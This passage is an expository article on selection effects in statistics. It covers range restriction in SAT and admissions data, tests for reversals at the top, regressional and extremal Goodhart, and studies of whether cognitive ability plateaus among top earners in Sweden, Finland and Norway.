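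School grades do worse, with a correlation with success of about −0.17 among admitted students in the normal model, even though better grades do go with more success. Someone who looked only at admitted students might conclude that the school should prefer applicants with bad grades. A regression on both predictors avoids this mistake, because selecting students on those predictors leaves the slopes unchanged at 0.6 and 0.2.

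### The SAT and college grades

Marini and colleagues compared the SAT scores of 111,899 students who entered 70 American four-year colleges in 2018 with their first-year college grades. The correlation was 0.32, or 0.53 after correction for range restriction. The same correction raised the correlation between high school grades and first-year grades from 0.37 to 0.57, and the correlation for both predictors together from 0.43 to 0.63.

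The raw correlation for the SAT was almost the same at the more selective public colleges (0.31) as at the less selective ones (0.32). But scores at the more selective colleges were less spread out, with an SD of 130 points instead of 160, so the correction raised their correlation more, to 0.55 compared with 0.50.

Among students with straight A's in high school, average first-year college grades rose with SAT scores, from 3.21 for scores of 1000 to 1190, to 3.40 for 1200 to 1390, and 3.56 for 1400 and above. The steps are smaller than those lower down the scale, perhaps because grades can't go much above 4. The slope is also clear at the most selective colleges. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores there predicted first-year grades with a normalized slope four times that of high school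 grades.

Researchers in Germany were able to observe predictors of medical students' academic performance both before and after selection. In *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance*, Jaehn, Hissbach and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had taken one of two admission tests, which gave them a sample of 2,113 medical students. Better test scores went with better school grades, but the correlation fell from 0.28 for both tests among all test-takers to 0.10 and 0.08 among those admitted.

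Collider bias would produce this pattern, but the effect here is much weaker than the formula predicts. If the schools had taken the top quarter on an equally weighted sum, the correlation would have been about −0.4. Real admissions are messier, since schools use different rules and some applicants go elsewhere. Correcting for range restriction also had a small effect, raising one test's correlation with preclinical grades from 0.18 to 0.23 and the other's from 0.35 to 0.36. We therefore shouldn't expect a correction as large as the SAT's everywhere.

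### Correcting for the missing applicants

Karl Pearson worked out early in the twentieth century how selection changes correlations, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike later turned such results into standard corrections for test scores. The simplest, known as case A, applies when selection is on X alone. If r is the correlation in the selected group and u is the SD of X among all applicants divided by its SD in the selected group, the estimate for all applicants is

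ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

(Zimmermann and colleagues print the formula without the square on the second u.) In the top 10 percent of the normal model, r is 0.23 and u is 2.43, and the formula recovers the original correlation of 0.5.

Case A assumes that the relationship is a straight line with the same slope above and below the cutoff, that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere, and that only X affected selection. Thorndike's case C relaxes the last assumption by including the combined score that the school used. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their simulation 1,000 times with 20 percent admitted, case A's estimate was on average 0.10 too low, while case C's average was almost exactly right. But with only 10 percent admitted, case C's error in a single run could be anywhere from about −0.24 to +0.15.

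Marini and colleagues corrected the correlation using a multivariable method from D. N. Lawley's 1943 note on Pearson's formulas. Their reference population was everyone graduating from high school in 2018 who had taken the SAT, so the corrected 0.53 is an estimate for that whole group. Most of those people would never have applied to any particular college in the sample. The correlation between SAT scores and grades among a college's own applicants would probably be between 0.32 and 0.53.

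Schonemann and Heene (2009), in *Predictive validities*, are skeptical of such corrections. They cite tests by Frederic Lord in 1960 in which the spread of measurement errors changed with ability, as it would if scores had a floor and a ceiling. They add that testing organizations readily make corrections that raise a test's apparent validity but are slower to make those that lower it. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, however, reports that corrected correlations are usually less biased than raw ones, even when the assumptions fail. Both points seem partly right. The raw correlation is known to be too low for the wider population, so even a rough correction is likely to be an improvement, but the correction depends on what happens in a part of the range where nobody has observed any outcomes.

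Schonemann and Heene's alternative is to admit a random sample of applicants whatever their scores and see how they do, and they wondered why no one had tried it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers that came close to this. Learners who failed the theory test were allowed to take the practical test anyway, so the researchers knew the true correlation between the two. When they deleted the practical test results of those who had failed the theory test, a statistical method for filling in missing data recovered that correlation well.

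### When the weak correlation is the right one

Cyril Burt, a British psychologist, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam's value for selection by how well it ranks the people it has selected. A weak correlation among admitted students does not justify dropping the exam. A negative correlation between two talents among these students also does not show that one talent comes at the expense of the other. Small suggests that the stereotype of the bookish student who is hopeless in the laboratory may get some of its support from this kind of selection. However, a weak correlation among elites does not show that the correlation is strong in the population, since it could be weak everywhere.

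Some decisions involve only the elite. Suppose ten people are drawn at random from the top 1 percent on X, one must be chosen, and X correlates at 0.5 with Y in the general population. Choosing the person with the highest X gains about 0.3 SD of Y over choosing at random, compared with 0.77 SD if the ten come from the general population. The gain is smaller among the elite because they differ much less on X. A committee awarding a prize among students it has already admitted should use the correlation for those students and look more closely at what admissions did not measure.

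Schonemann and Heene argue that a weak test can be worse than random admission, but their example compares two different measures. In the example, 60 percent of applicants are qualified, the school has places for 30 percent, and the test correlates at 0.15 with being qualified. They compare the share of the test's decisions that are correct, 50 percent, with the share of randomly admitted students who are qualified, 60 percent. The second figure ignores the qualified applicants whom a lottery would reject. When all decisions are counted, random admission is right 46 percent of the time. The test also raises the share of qualified students among those admitted from 60 to 67 percent. Whether this modest gain justifies a three-and-a-half-hour test depends on the number of places and the quality of the applicants as well as on the correlation.

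A weak correlation among admitted students can also be a sign that the school relies on the test too much. In one of Small's simulations, test scores and research experience mattered equally for performance, but the admissions rule gave the test twice the weight. Among the admitted students, test scores had no significant correlation with performance. In the lower tier the correlation was clearly negative, because students with little research experience had got in on high scores. In that case, it would make sense to give the test less weight rather than abolish it.

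## Telling chance divergence from a relationship that changes at the top

In the normal model, more of X always goes with more of Y on average, and the tails diverge only because other causes also affect Y. Lewis considered a rival explanation he called "too much of a good thing". A very tall basketball player might lose agility, a tennis player who works mainly on the serve might neglect the rest of the game, and extremely high intelligence might bring a greater risk of mental illness that reduces earnings. He guessed that hidden trade-offs like these are common, but thought it would be strange if every pair of diverging variables had one. That is a good reason to start with the simpler normal model, although any particular case could still involve a trade-off.

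Suppose each of 1,111 players has one of four height scores. In the first model, skill equals height plus other causes with an SD of 1. In the second, height's contribution to skill equals the height score up to 3 but drops to 2 for the tallest player, and the other causes have an SD of 0.3.

| Height | Players | Constant link: average skill | Constant link: best player, on average | Reversal: average skill | Reversal: best player, on average |
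|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |

The tallest player is not the best about 78 percent of the time in the first model and almost always in the second. Learning just that the tallest player is not the best therefore raises the odds of a reversal by a factor of only about 1.3.

### The average and the spread at each level

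The two models differ in the average skill at the greatest height, which is 4 in one and 2 in the other. In principle, we can tell the models apart by plotting the average of Y at each level of X and seeing whether the line keeps rising. But few people are at the top, and in this example the "average" there is one player's score.

In the normal model with ρ = 0.5, people above +3 SD on X average about +1.6 SD on Y. If the benefit of X stopped at +2 SD, they would average only +1.0 SD. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 15 people above +3 SD, even if they already knew the rest of the regression line exactly. A random sample of 1,000 typically includes only one or two such people, so the researcher would need a sample of roughly 11,000.

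If the other causes of Y are independent of X, the spread of Y around its average is the same at every level of X. A wider spread at the top suggests that something else has changed, which can make the average misleading. Suppose that at X = 4, four people in five have a Y of 4, as the line predicts, but the fifth has a medical condition that lowers Y to −1. The average is then 3, the same as at X = 3, which looks like a plateau although most people still benefit from a higher X.

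The sample should also be unselected. Selecting on the sum of X and Y, as many colleges roughly do, can make the slope negative in the sample even when it is positive in the population.

### Why a fitted quadratic misleads

Researchers who suspect a reversal usually fit a quadratic curve, y = ax + bx² + c, and check whether b differs significantly from zero. In *Two-lines*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Simonsohn (2017) shows that this test can give the wrong answer every time. It can indicate a reversal in y = log(x), which always rises, and in other cases it can miss a real reversal however large the sample.

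The logarithm makes it easy to see why. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best-fitting quadratic is approximately

y = 1.27 + 0.08x − 0.0005x².

This curve peaks at x = 80 and then falls, while the true values keep rising, from 4.38 at x = 80 to 4.61 at x = 100. A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so fitting the logarithm's sharp bend at low values of x also makes the fitted curve turn downward at high values.

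Simonsohn's alternative, published as *Two Lines* (2018), fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. The test finds a reversal only if the slopes have opposite signs and both are statistically significant. The lines need not meet, because each line estimates only the average slope in its region, whatever the shape of the curve. In the logarithm example, both slopes are positive wherever the break is, so the test correctly finds no reversal.

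Choosing where to divide the data is the hard part. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure places the break so that it strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In his simulations, this detected real reversals more often than the other methods he tried. Splitting the data at the peak of the fitted quadratic, which he had proposed earlier, did worst.

That earlier version appeared in Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, which discusses a study of whether sports teams can have too much talent. The study had reported a reversal in basketball and soccer using quadratics. Nelson and Simonsohn contacted the researchers, who proposed rerunning the analysis with two lines and shared the results. In basketball, the second slope was negative (p = 0.026, where p is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true slope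 were zero). In soccer, it was not significant (p = 0.53). The basketball result supports a reversal, though not overwhelmingly. The soccer result is only weak evidence against one, because this version of the test is the most likely to miss a reversal.

Unequal spread can also produce false reversals in the two-lines test. A reader, Yair Heller, found an example where the data were noisier in the flat part of the curve and the test gave a false reversal about 20 percent of the time. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which allow the amount of noise to vary along the line.

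Even the corrected test detects only a change of sign, so it doesn't count a plateau as a reversal. It can also miss a reversal that affects only the top 0.1% of people, because the second line averages over the whole upper region. Researchers still use quadratics, though. A more recent post on Data Colada criticizes a paper that used one to describe how creativity varies with AI involvement.

### How test ceilings imitate a plateau

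A test with a maximum score can create a plateau in the data even if the underlying relationship has none. Suppose X and Y correlate at 0.9, but the test for Y can't record anything above +2 SD. People at +2, +3 and +4 SD on X truly average 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 SD on Y, but their recorded scores average about 1.7, 2.0 and 2.0.

If the test for X has a ceiling, everyone above it gets the same score, so the scores can't show whether Y keeps rising with X beyond that point. If the test has too few hard questions, scores just below the maximum may differ mainly because of careless mistakes. Those differences then reflect little of the variation in true X, and Y rises less with the score than it would if the test measured X accurately.

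Many people scoring at or near the maximum is a warning sign of both problems. The best remedy is a harder test, since no statistical method can recover differences between people that the test never recorded. This matters for any plateau found in data on income and ability test scores.

### When the luckiest settings supply the winners

Top performers can have lower average ability than those just below them, even though ability always helps. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows how this happens when some people's results depend much more on luck than others' do.

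In one simulation, according to an account on the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, five million players each played 50 rounds. Before starting, each player drew a skill rating and a number that determined how much the result of one round affected the next. Success made success in the next round more likely, and failure made failure more likely. The players with the very best results were often less skilled than those just below them.

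In a simpler version, a player's skill is the chance of winning a round and is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Rounds are independent for half the players, while for the other half the first result repeats in every later round.

| Successes in 50 rounds | Average skill |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 35 | 0.595 |
| 50 | 0.51 |

A player with 35 successes must have played independent rounds, and very probably has a skill of 0.6. Even the best players would get a perfect score in independent rounds only about once in 120 billion attempts, so nearly everyone with 50 successes won a single lucky round, which is weak evidence of skill. By the same reasoning, players with no successes are on average more skilled than those with 15.

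Average skill can dip as performance rises even when success doesn't lead to further success. Suppose skill has an SD of 1 and performance is skill plus normally distributed luck, with an SD of 0.5 in half of all jobs and 3 in the rest. Average skill is about 0.78 among people who perform at 2, but only about 0.43 among those who perform at 4, because nearly all of them have the jobs where luck matters more. At a performance of 8, the average is back up to 0.8, so the dip in this example is in the middle of the range. Within each kind of job, average skill rises in a straight line with performance, so the dip appears only when the two kinds are pooled.

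Liu later found a similar pattern among 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single reached only about number 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results for their next single. If the relationship were constant and luck affected every act equally, we would expect the biggest hits to have the best follow-ups. A ceiling at number one could flatten this relationship but wouldn't reverse it. The next single is only an indirect measure of talent, though, because promotion and changing tastes also affect how it charts.

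Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgment. Huge hits are rare, so a careful forecaster rarely predicts one. A reckless forecaster who often predicts them is usually wrong, but is more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a model of repeated selection in which performance in each period is skill plus luck. If luck has a heavy tail and carries over from one period to the next, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall. Early rounds mostly remove the unskilled, but the last people left are those with enormous and lasting luck.

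### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, drew a related distinction in 2017 when he divided Goodhart's law into four types. Two concern selection alone, and the other two involve interventions or agents with different goals. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple models of each type.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting on a measure selects for its error as well as for the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is normally distributed error, and they identify the effect with the tails coming apart. They consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

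Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the measure relates to the goal differently than it did in the cases people have observed. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, had a growth disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A line fitted to the heights and skills of ordinary basketball players would have predicted that he was a superb player.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a relationship can change at the top. In the first, model insufficiency, a single rule holds everywhere, but people have learned only a simplified version of it. Suppose the true rule relating a goal G to a metric M is G = M − 0.02M³. For M between −1 and 1, the simpler rule G = M is off by at most 0.02. But at M = 4, G is only about 2.7, and at M = 7 it is 0.14.

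In the second, a change in regime, the rule itself changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it can handle. The relationship between recorded wind speed and damage changes near the top of the gauge's range, much as a test ceiling changes the relationship between scores and ability.

Garrabrant's original example starts with two correlated normal variables and removes every case outside a large circle. With a correlation of 0.9 and a radius of 4 SD, this removes only about 0.4 percent of cases, so it barely affects the relationship in ordinary data. By the regression line, a case with a measure of 3.9 should have a goal value of about 3.5, but inside the circle its goal value can't be higher than 0.9.

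*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about AI agents, compares the distinction to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it, as Smith and Winkler's shrinkage does. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship may change sharply and without warning. The two-lines test doesn't solve this problem, because it can detect a reversal only when there are data on both sides of it.

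### Where the categories blur

Heavy-tailed error is hard to classify as either chance divergence or a changing relationship. The equation M = G + ξ (measure equals goal plus error) holds at every value of M, so the underlying relationship doesn't change, and selecting on M also selects for error, as in regressional Goodhart. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the result depends on the error's tail, and a line fitted to ordinary cases can be badly wrong at the extreme.

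Better results are good news up to a point, after which they become evidence of a mistake. Cunningham (2024), in *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, gives the example of an online experiment. If a change to a website raises sales by 2 percent, with a margin of error of 1 percent, the result is persuasive. A rise of 50 percent with the same margin more likely means that someone set up the experiment incorrectly.

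He derives the condition from Tweedie's formula, which can recover the expected value of a hidden normal component from the distribution of a sum. If the goal is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ², and the error is independent of it, the average goal at a measure of m is

E[G | M = m] = −σ² × (slope of log f at m),

where f is the density of M. If the error is also normal, log f gets steeper at a constant rate, so the average goal rises in a straight line. If f falls exponentially, the slope is constant and the average goal levels off. If f falls as m^(−β), the average goal is σ²β/m, which shrinks toward zero. With σ = 1 and β = 3.5, it is about 0.35 at m = 10 and half that at m = 20.

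The average goal falls wherever the graph of log f curves upward. Someone who knows that the goal is normal and the error independent can therefore detect the bend from the distribution of the measure alone. This doesn't work if the goal may also have a heavy tail.

The shape of the relationship also depends on which variable is averaged. In Lewis's model of wealth, the average wealth at each level of intelligence follows a straight line even if the other causes of wealth have heavy tails, provided they are independent of intelligence and have a finite average. But with heavy tails, great wealth usually comes from one of those other causes, so the average intelligence at each level of wealth can bend. Average intelligence can therefore plateau among the wealthy even if intelligence helps just as much at the top as anywhere else.

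Where researchers can observe the goal, they can use the same asymmetry to tell heavy-tailed error from a real reversal. If the error is independent of the goal, plotting the average measure at each level of the goal gives a straight line, however heavy the error's tail. The spread of goal values among cases with the same high measure can also help. When the error is heavy-tailed, these cases may split into a group with very high goal values and a group with ordinary ones, and their average may not be typical of either group.

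Measuring the top cases again is often more practical. If large one-time errors raised their first scores, most of them will score much lower the second time, and those that still score high will be the ones worth choosing. If the relationship reverses at the top, the same cases will score high again and still do badly on the goal, so it is better to choose cases with more moderate scores.

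## Intelligence, income and achievement at the extreme top

According to the threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps people achieve more only up to some level, often put at an IQ of 120. IQ scores have an average of 100 and usually an SD of 15, so 120 is 1.33 SDs above average, and about 9 percent of people score higher.

Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name Donald MacKinnon, Joseph Renzulli and Howard Gardner among the researchers who have suggested a threshold. MacKinnon studied creative architects and found almost no correlation between their intelligence scores and experts' ratings of their creativity. This is plausible, because architects need enough ability to master the technical side of the job, but after that, taste, persistence and good clients may matter more than another ten points of IQ.

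Selection alone could also explain MacKinnon's result, since architects have already got through a demanding training.

The average IQ of successful people is also easy to mistake for a level above which more intelligence doesn't help. In the normal model, if intelligence and achievement correlate at 0.5, the most successful 1 percent have an average IQ of 120, and about half of them score lower. Expected achievement in this model rises with IQ both below and above 120.

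Another source of the hypothesis is the psychologist Lewis Terman's study of 1,528 children with very high test scores, which began in 1920. William Shockley, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, took the test as a boy but scored too low to join, and none of the children who did join won a Nobel Prize. This is weak evidence because Nobel Prizes are rare. If one child in a million wins one, and each child in Terman's group had a hundred times that chance, the expected number of winners would be only 0.15.

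### Differences within the top 1 percent

To test the hypothesis, researchers need many people far above the supposed threshold and a test hard enough to tell them apart. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that began in the 1970s, has both. It gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which is meant for students about to apply to college. Benbow (2009) points out that such children reach the ceiling of ordinary tests, although the top 1 percent covers more than a third of the ability range, from an IQ of about 137 to over 200. The upper figure can't come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, on which fewer than one person in 70 billion would score above 200. But the top 1 percent do differ by more than an ordinary school test can show.

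Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls in the top 1 percent for 20 years. In these cohorts, 28 percent of the men and 24 percent of the women earned doctorates (Lubinski, 2006), compared with under 2 percent of the general population.

Everyone in the top 1 percent is above 120, so a high average for the group is compatible with a threshold at that level. If the threshold hypothesis were right, the top and bottom quarters of the group would do equally well. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report that the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate, publish research or literary work, secure a patent, or have an income in the top 5 percent by their mid-thirties. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population, in which about 1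 percent of people hold a patent.

The normal model predicts the same pattern. Suppose intelligence correlates with achievement at 0.5, and the most accomplished 1 percent of the population each get a patent. The patent rates that follow from these assumptions are calculated, not taken from SMPY.

| Group | Average ability | Share with a patent | Share in the top one in 10,000 on achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
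| General population | 0 SD | 1% | 0.01% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | +2.4 SD | 9% | 0.17% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | +3.1 SD | 19% | 0.7% |

People in the top quarter are twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to get a patent and about four times as likely to reach the highest level of achievement. With around 490 people in each quarter, researchers would be very unlikely to miss a difference in patents this large. Even so, four out of five people in the top quarter have no patent, and 99 percent don't reach the highest level.

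One objection is that a high score at 13 might lead to success by bringing advantages, such as a place at a better university, whether or not the extra ability is useful later. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) addressed part of this objection by comparing people with the same level of degree. The study followed 1,586 people from the top 1 percent for more than 25 years. At each degree level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with the early math score. Comparing people with the same degree tends to make ability look less important, because of collider bias, so the result is fairly good evidence against a threshold. However, people with the same degree can still have had different teachers, colleges and encouragement.

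*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, covers an even more extreme group, 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent before age 13. By their mid-thirties, they were about as successful as 586 former graduate students of leading American mathematics, engineering and physical science programs. A single test before age 13 had identified successful people about as well as those programs did, even though the programs chose their students as adults and could judge them by years of academic work.

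Causes other than intelligence still matter a great deal. Lubinski reports that 27 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women in Terman's study of gifted children earned doctorates, compared with 30 and 5 percent in a gifted group from 1960. Between 1920 and a third group in the 1970s, the share for men hardly changed, but the share for women rose from 4 to 24 percent. Intelligence can't explain this, since all three groups were in roughly the top 1 percent. The kind of ability matters too. Park (2007) examined whether different patterns of early talent lead to creative work in the humanities or in science and technology.

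### Curvature in representative samples

SMPY's participants were volunteers from talent searches, so they may not be typical of people with their scores. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good*, used four representative cohorts with 48,558 American and British participants to compare straight-line and curved relationships between ability in youth and later education, work, health and social life. Most relationships were close to a straight line or practically zero. Nearly all the curvature was too small to matter in practice, and they found no support for a threshold beyond which greater ability stops helping.

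Finding only slight curvature doesn't rule out a threshold at an IQ of 120, because only 9 percent of people score above it. If an outcome rose by 0.5 SD for each SD of ability up to 120 and then stopped rising, adding a quadratic term would explain only about 0.3 percent more of the variance, which most readers would call negligible.

The slope among people with IQs above 120 is a better test, and the cohorts are large enough for it. About 4,400 participants should be in that range. If all of them had data on the same outcome, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.03, so a slope of 0.5 or even 0.3 would be easy to distinguish from zero. The cohorts provide much less evidence about the extreme top, since only about 50 participants would be in the top 0.1 percent. SMPY has many more people in that group.

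Clearer Thinking ran its own check and also found mostly negligible differences between people with low, average and high IQs. Czerwinski (2025) warns that questionnaires may not measure the same thing at different levels of intelligence, which could create a false bend or hide a real one. This affects studies of mental health more than studies of patents or taxable income.

### The Swedish plateau

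The best evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take a cognitive test for military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched the scores of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A similar but weaker plateau appeared among the most prestigious occupations. Linköping University (2023) gives accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament as examples of occupations that differ in prestige but not in average ability.

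Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted a plateau because they expected family background and early luck to matter more at the top. A good first job improves the chance of getting another, so small differences in luck can grow over a career. The researchers concluded that ability above a certain wage plays "no role in differentiating wages," as quoted in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*.

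This can be consistent with the SMPY results because the two studies measured different curves. SMPY measured how much people achieved at each level of ability, while the Swedish study measured how able men were at each level of income. As with Galton's table of heights, reversing which variable is held fixed can give different results.

In the normal model, with both variables converted to ranks and then to SD units, both curves are straight lines with no plateau. But luck with a heavier tail can flatten the curve for average ability. The table gives average ability at each level of earnings in two versions of Lewis's toy model of wealth, with luck as the second cause. Luck is normally distributed in one version and exponentially distributed in the other.

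| Earnings percentile | Average ability, normal luck | Average ability, exponential luck |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.00 SD | +0.12 SD |
| 80th | +0.60 SD | +0.73 SD |
| 90th | +0.91 SD | +0.92 SD |
| 99th | +1.64 SD | +1.00 SD |
| 99.9th | +2.19 SD | +1.00 SD |

Ability is equally useful in both versions, but when luck is exponentially distributed, average ability hardly increases with earnings above the 90th percentile, much as in Sweden. Luck with an even heavier tail could explain the slight dip in average ability among the top 1 percent of earners.

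The exponential version assumes an unrealistically strong correlation of 0.71 between ability and earnings. At a correlation of 0.4, the plateau would be at only +0.44 SD, less than half the height of the Swedish one. The model therefore shows that a plateau can appear while ability keeps its full effect, but not that this happened in Sweden.

Even if Keuschnigg and colleagues are right that ability has no effect on wages among high earners, the threshold hypothesis would not follow. Suppose ability affects who reaches the top 10 percent of earners, as in the normal model with a correlation of 0.5, and luck alone then decides their order. Average ability would plateau completely, at about +0.9 SD for every income level within the top 10 percent. But the chance of reaching the top 1 percent would still rise with ability, from 1.8 percent at +1 SD to 3.7 percent at +2 SD and 6.0 percent at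 +3 SD, because people with more ability are more likely to reach the top 10 percent. Ability would help less than in the unmodified normal model, in which the chance at +3 SD is 17 percent.

### No plateau in Finland or Norway

Finland has similar military tests and tax records. Terviö (2023) used them to look for the same plateau in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* and didn't find one. His strictest sample had 336,000 men with test scores and 11 years of earnings, from ages 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar. Above that, average ability in Finland keeps rising and the curve becomes steeper.

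The normal model predicts the upper part of the Finnish curve quite well. The table gives men's average percentile on the cognitive test at three levels of earnings. The correlation of 0.43 was chosen to match the last row, so only the other two rows test the model.

| Earnings percentile | Finnish men | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 60 |
| 90th | 68 | 66 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 80 |

The model does badly in the lower half, where average ability in Finland is roughly flat up to the 40th percentile of earnings.

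In *Steeper at the Top*, Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. They also published their code and replication files. The results were very similar in both countries. Average ability rose fastest among the highest earners, and average earnings rose fastest among the men with the highest scores. Some men with high scores earned very little, but hardly any of the top earners had very low scores.

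The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported these findings under the title *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). That title could easily mislead, because percentiles near the top are farther apart in SD units. The step from the 98th to the 99th percentile is nearly five times as large as the step from the 90th to the 91st. A curve of ability against earnings percentile therefore gets steeper at the top even if each SD of earnings always goes with the same increase in ability. A curve of earnings in euros against ability also gets steeper if each increase in ability raises earnings by a constant percentage. The Finnish and Norwegian results are good evidence against a plateau, but the steepening alone doesn't show that ability matters more at the top.

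### Why Sweden might be different

One possible cause is the coarse Swedish test score, which runs only from 1 to 9. On a standard scale of this kind, each step is half an SD wide and the top score covers everyone above +1.75 SD, or an IQ of about 126, so men with IQs of 130 and 150 both get a 9.

The ceiling on test scores would flatten the curve somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain the plateau. Terviö plotted the Finnish data with both a nine-point score and a much finer one, and the shape hardly changed. He also compared the share of men with the highest score, a 9. In Finland it rises to 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners, while in Sweden it is flat from the 90th percentile of earnings and drops steeply after the 97th. A ceiling can't explain the Swedish drop, because it can hide differences among the men who get a 9 but can't reduce the number of top earners who get one.

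The Swedish sample is also smaller. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that the top 1 percent contains only about 590 men. The slight dip at the end may therefore be noise, but the small sample isn't enough to explain the plateau. Under the normal model that fits Finland, the top 1 percent of earners would score about half an SD higher than men between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and the standard error of the average for 590 men is only about 0.04 SD.

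The researchers also kept only 59,387 of the initial 670,203 men who had entered the labor market, partly because they required a test score and 11 years of earnings around age 40. Men with interrupted careers or long periods abroad could be missing. A similar requirement made little difference in Terviö's study of Finland, though the men missing from the Swedish data might be different.

A more promising explanation is that wages leave out much of the income of the rich. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. Each extra SD of ability went with about 22 percent more labor earnings and, among men who had capital income, about 80 percent more of it. If the ablest business owners take their profits as dividends or capital gains, they can be very rich without being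 top wage earners, which would lower average ability at the top of the wage distribution. However, Finland's tax system gives owners a similar incentive to do this, and Terviö's results barely changed when he left out income from self-employment.

Terviö also suggested that Swedes who later became top earners might have put less effort into the test. He had no evidence for this, and he called the difference between the countries a mystery.

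Another possibility is that some Swedish industries pay far more than ability would justify. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply while the ability of its workers did not rise, either on average or at the top. That fits the interpretation of Keuschnigg and colleagues. But it would explain the contrast with Finland and Norway only if such industries made up a larger share of top earners in Sweden, which the study doesn't establish.

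The blogger persistentruminator, in *IQ & Income*, proposed that the Swedish and Finnish results differ because the Swedish men were earlier in their careers. In the Swedish data, the link between ability and wages does get stronger with experience, and 20 years into a career the curve looks more like a bend than a plateau. But the main Swedish and Finnish results both use earnings between ages 35 and 45, so age can't explain the difference.

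None of these explanations is convincing yet. The Finnish and Norwegian studies together cover more than ten times as many men as the Swedish study, so they are better evidence of what usually happens. Still, the Swedish plateau is too wide to dismiss as chance. All three studies cover only men, and the University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the Swedish one measured only cognitive skills.

### Chief executives

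Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same Swedish military tests in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) to study chief executives. Their data covered more than a million men and included cognitive ability, height, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability. Chief executives were above the population average on all three measures, especially at large companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in roughly the top 17 percent on cognitive ability and about the top 5 percent on the three measures combined. The top 17 percent is close to +1 SD, where ability levels off among top earners.

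These scores are high but not exceptional. For each chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred other men in management had a better combination of traits. Men who have these traits are more likely to become chief executives, but the top 5 percent of a million men is 50,000 people, and Sweden has far fewer large companies than that.

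## Examples from sport and health

Grip strength and arm strength are the simplest case, since nobody thinks a strong arm weakens the hand. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives no correlation or sample size for its plot of the two, but David Lane's online statistics textbook has similar data on 149 people in physically demanding jobs, with r = 0.63. Under a normal model with that correlation, the person with the strongest arm has about a 15 percent chance of also having the strongest grip, and typically six or seven people have a stronger one. In the plot, only a couple of people have a stronger grip than the man with the strongest arm.

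### Height in basketball

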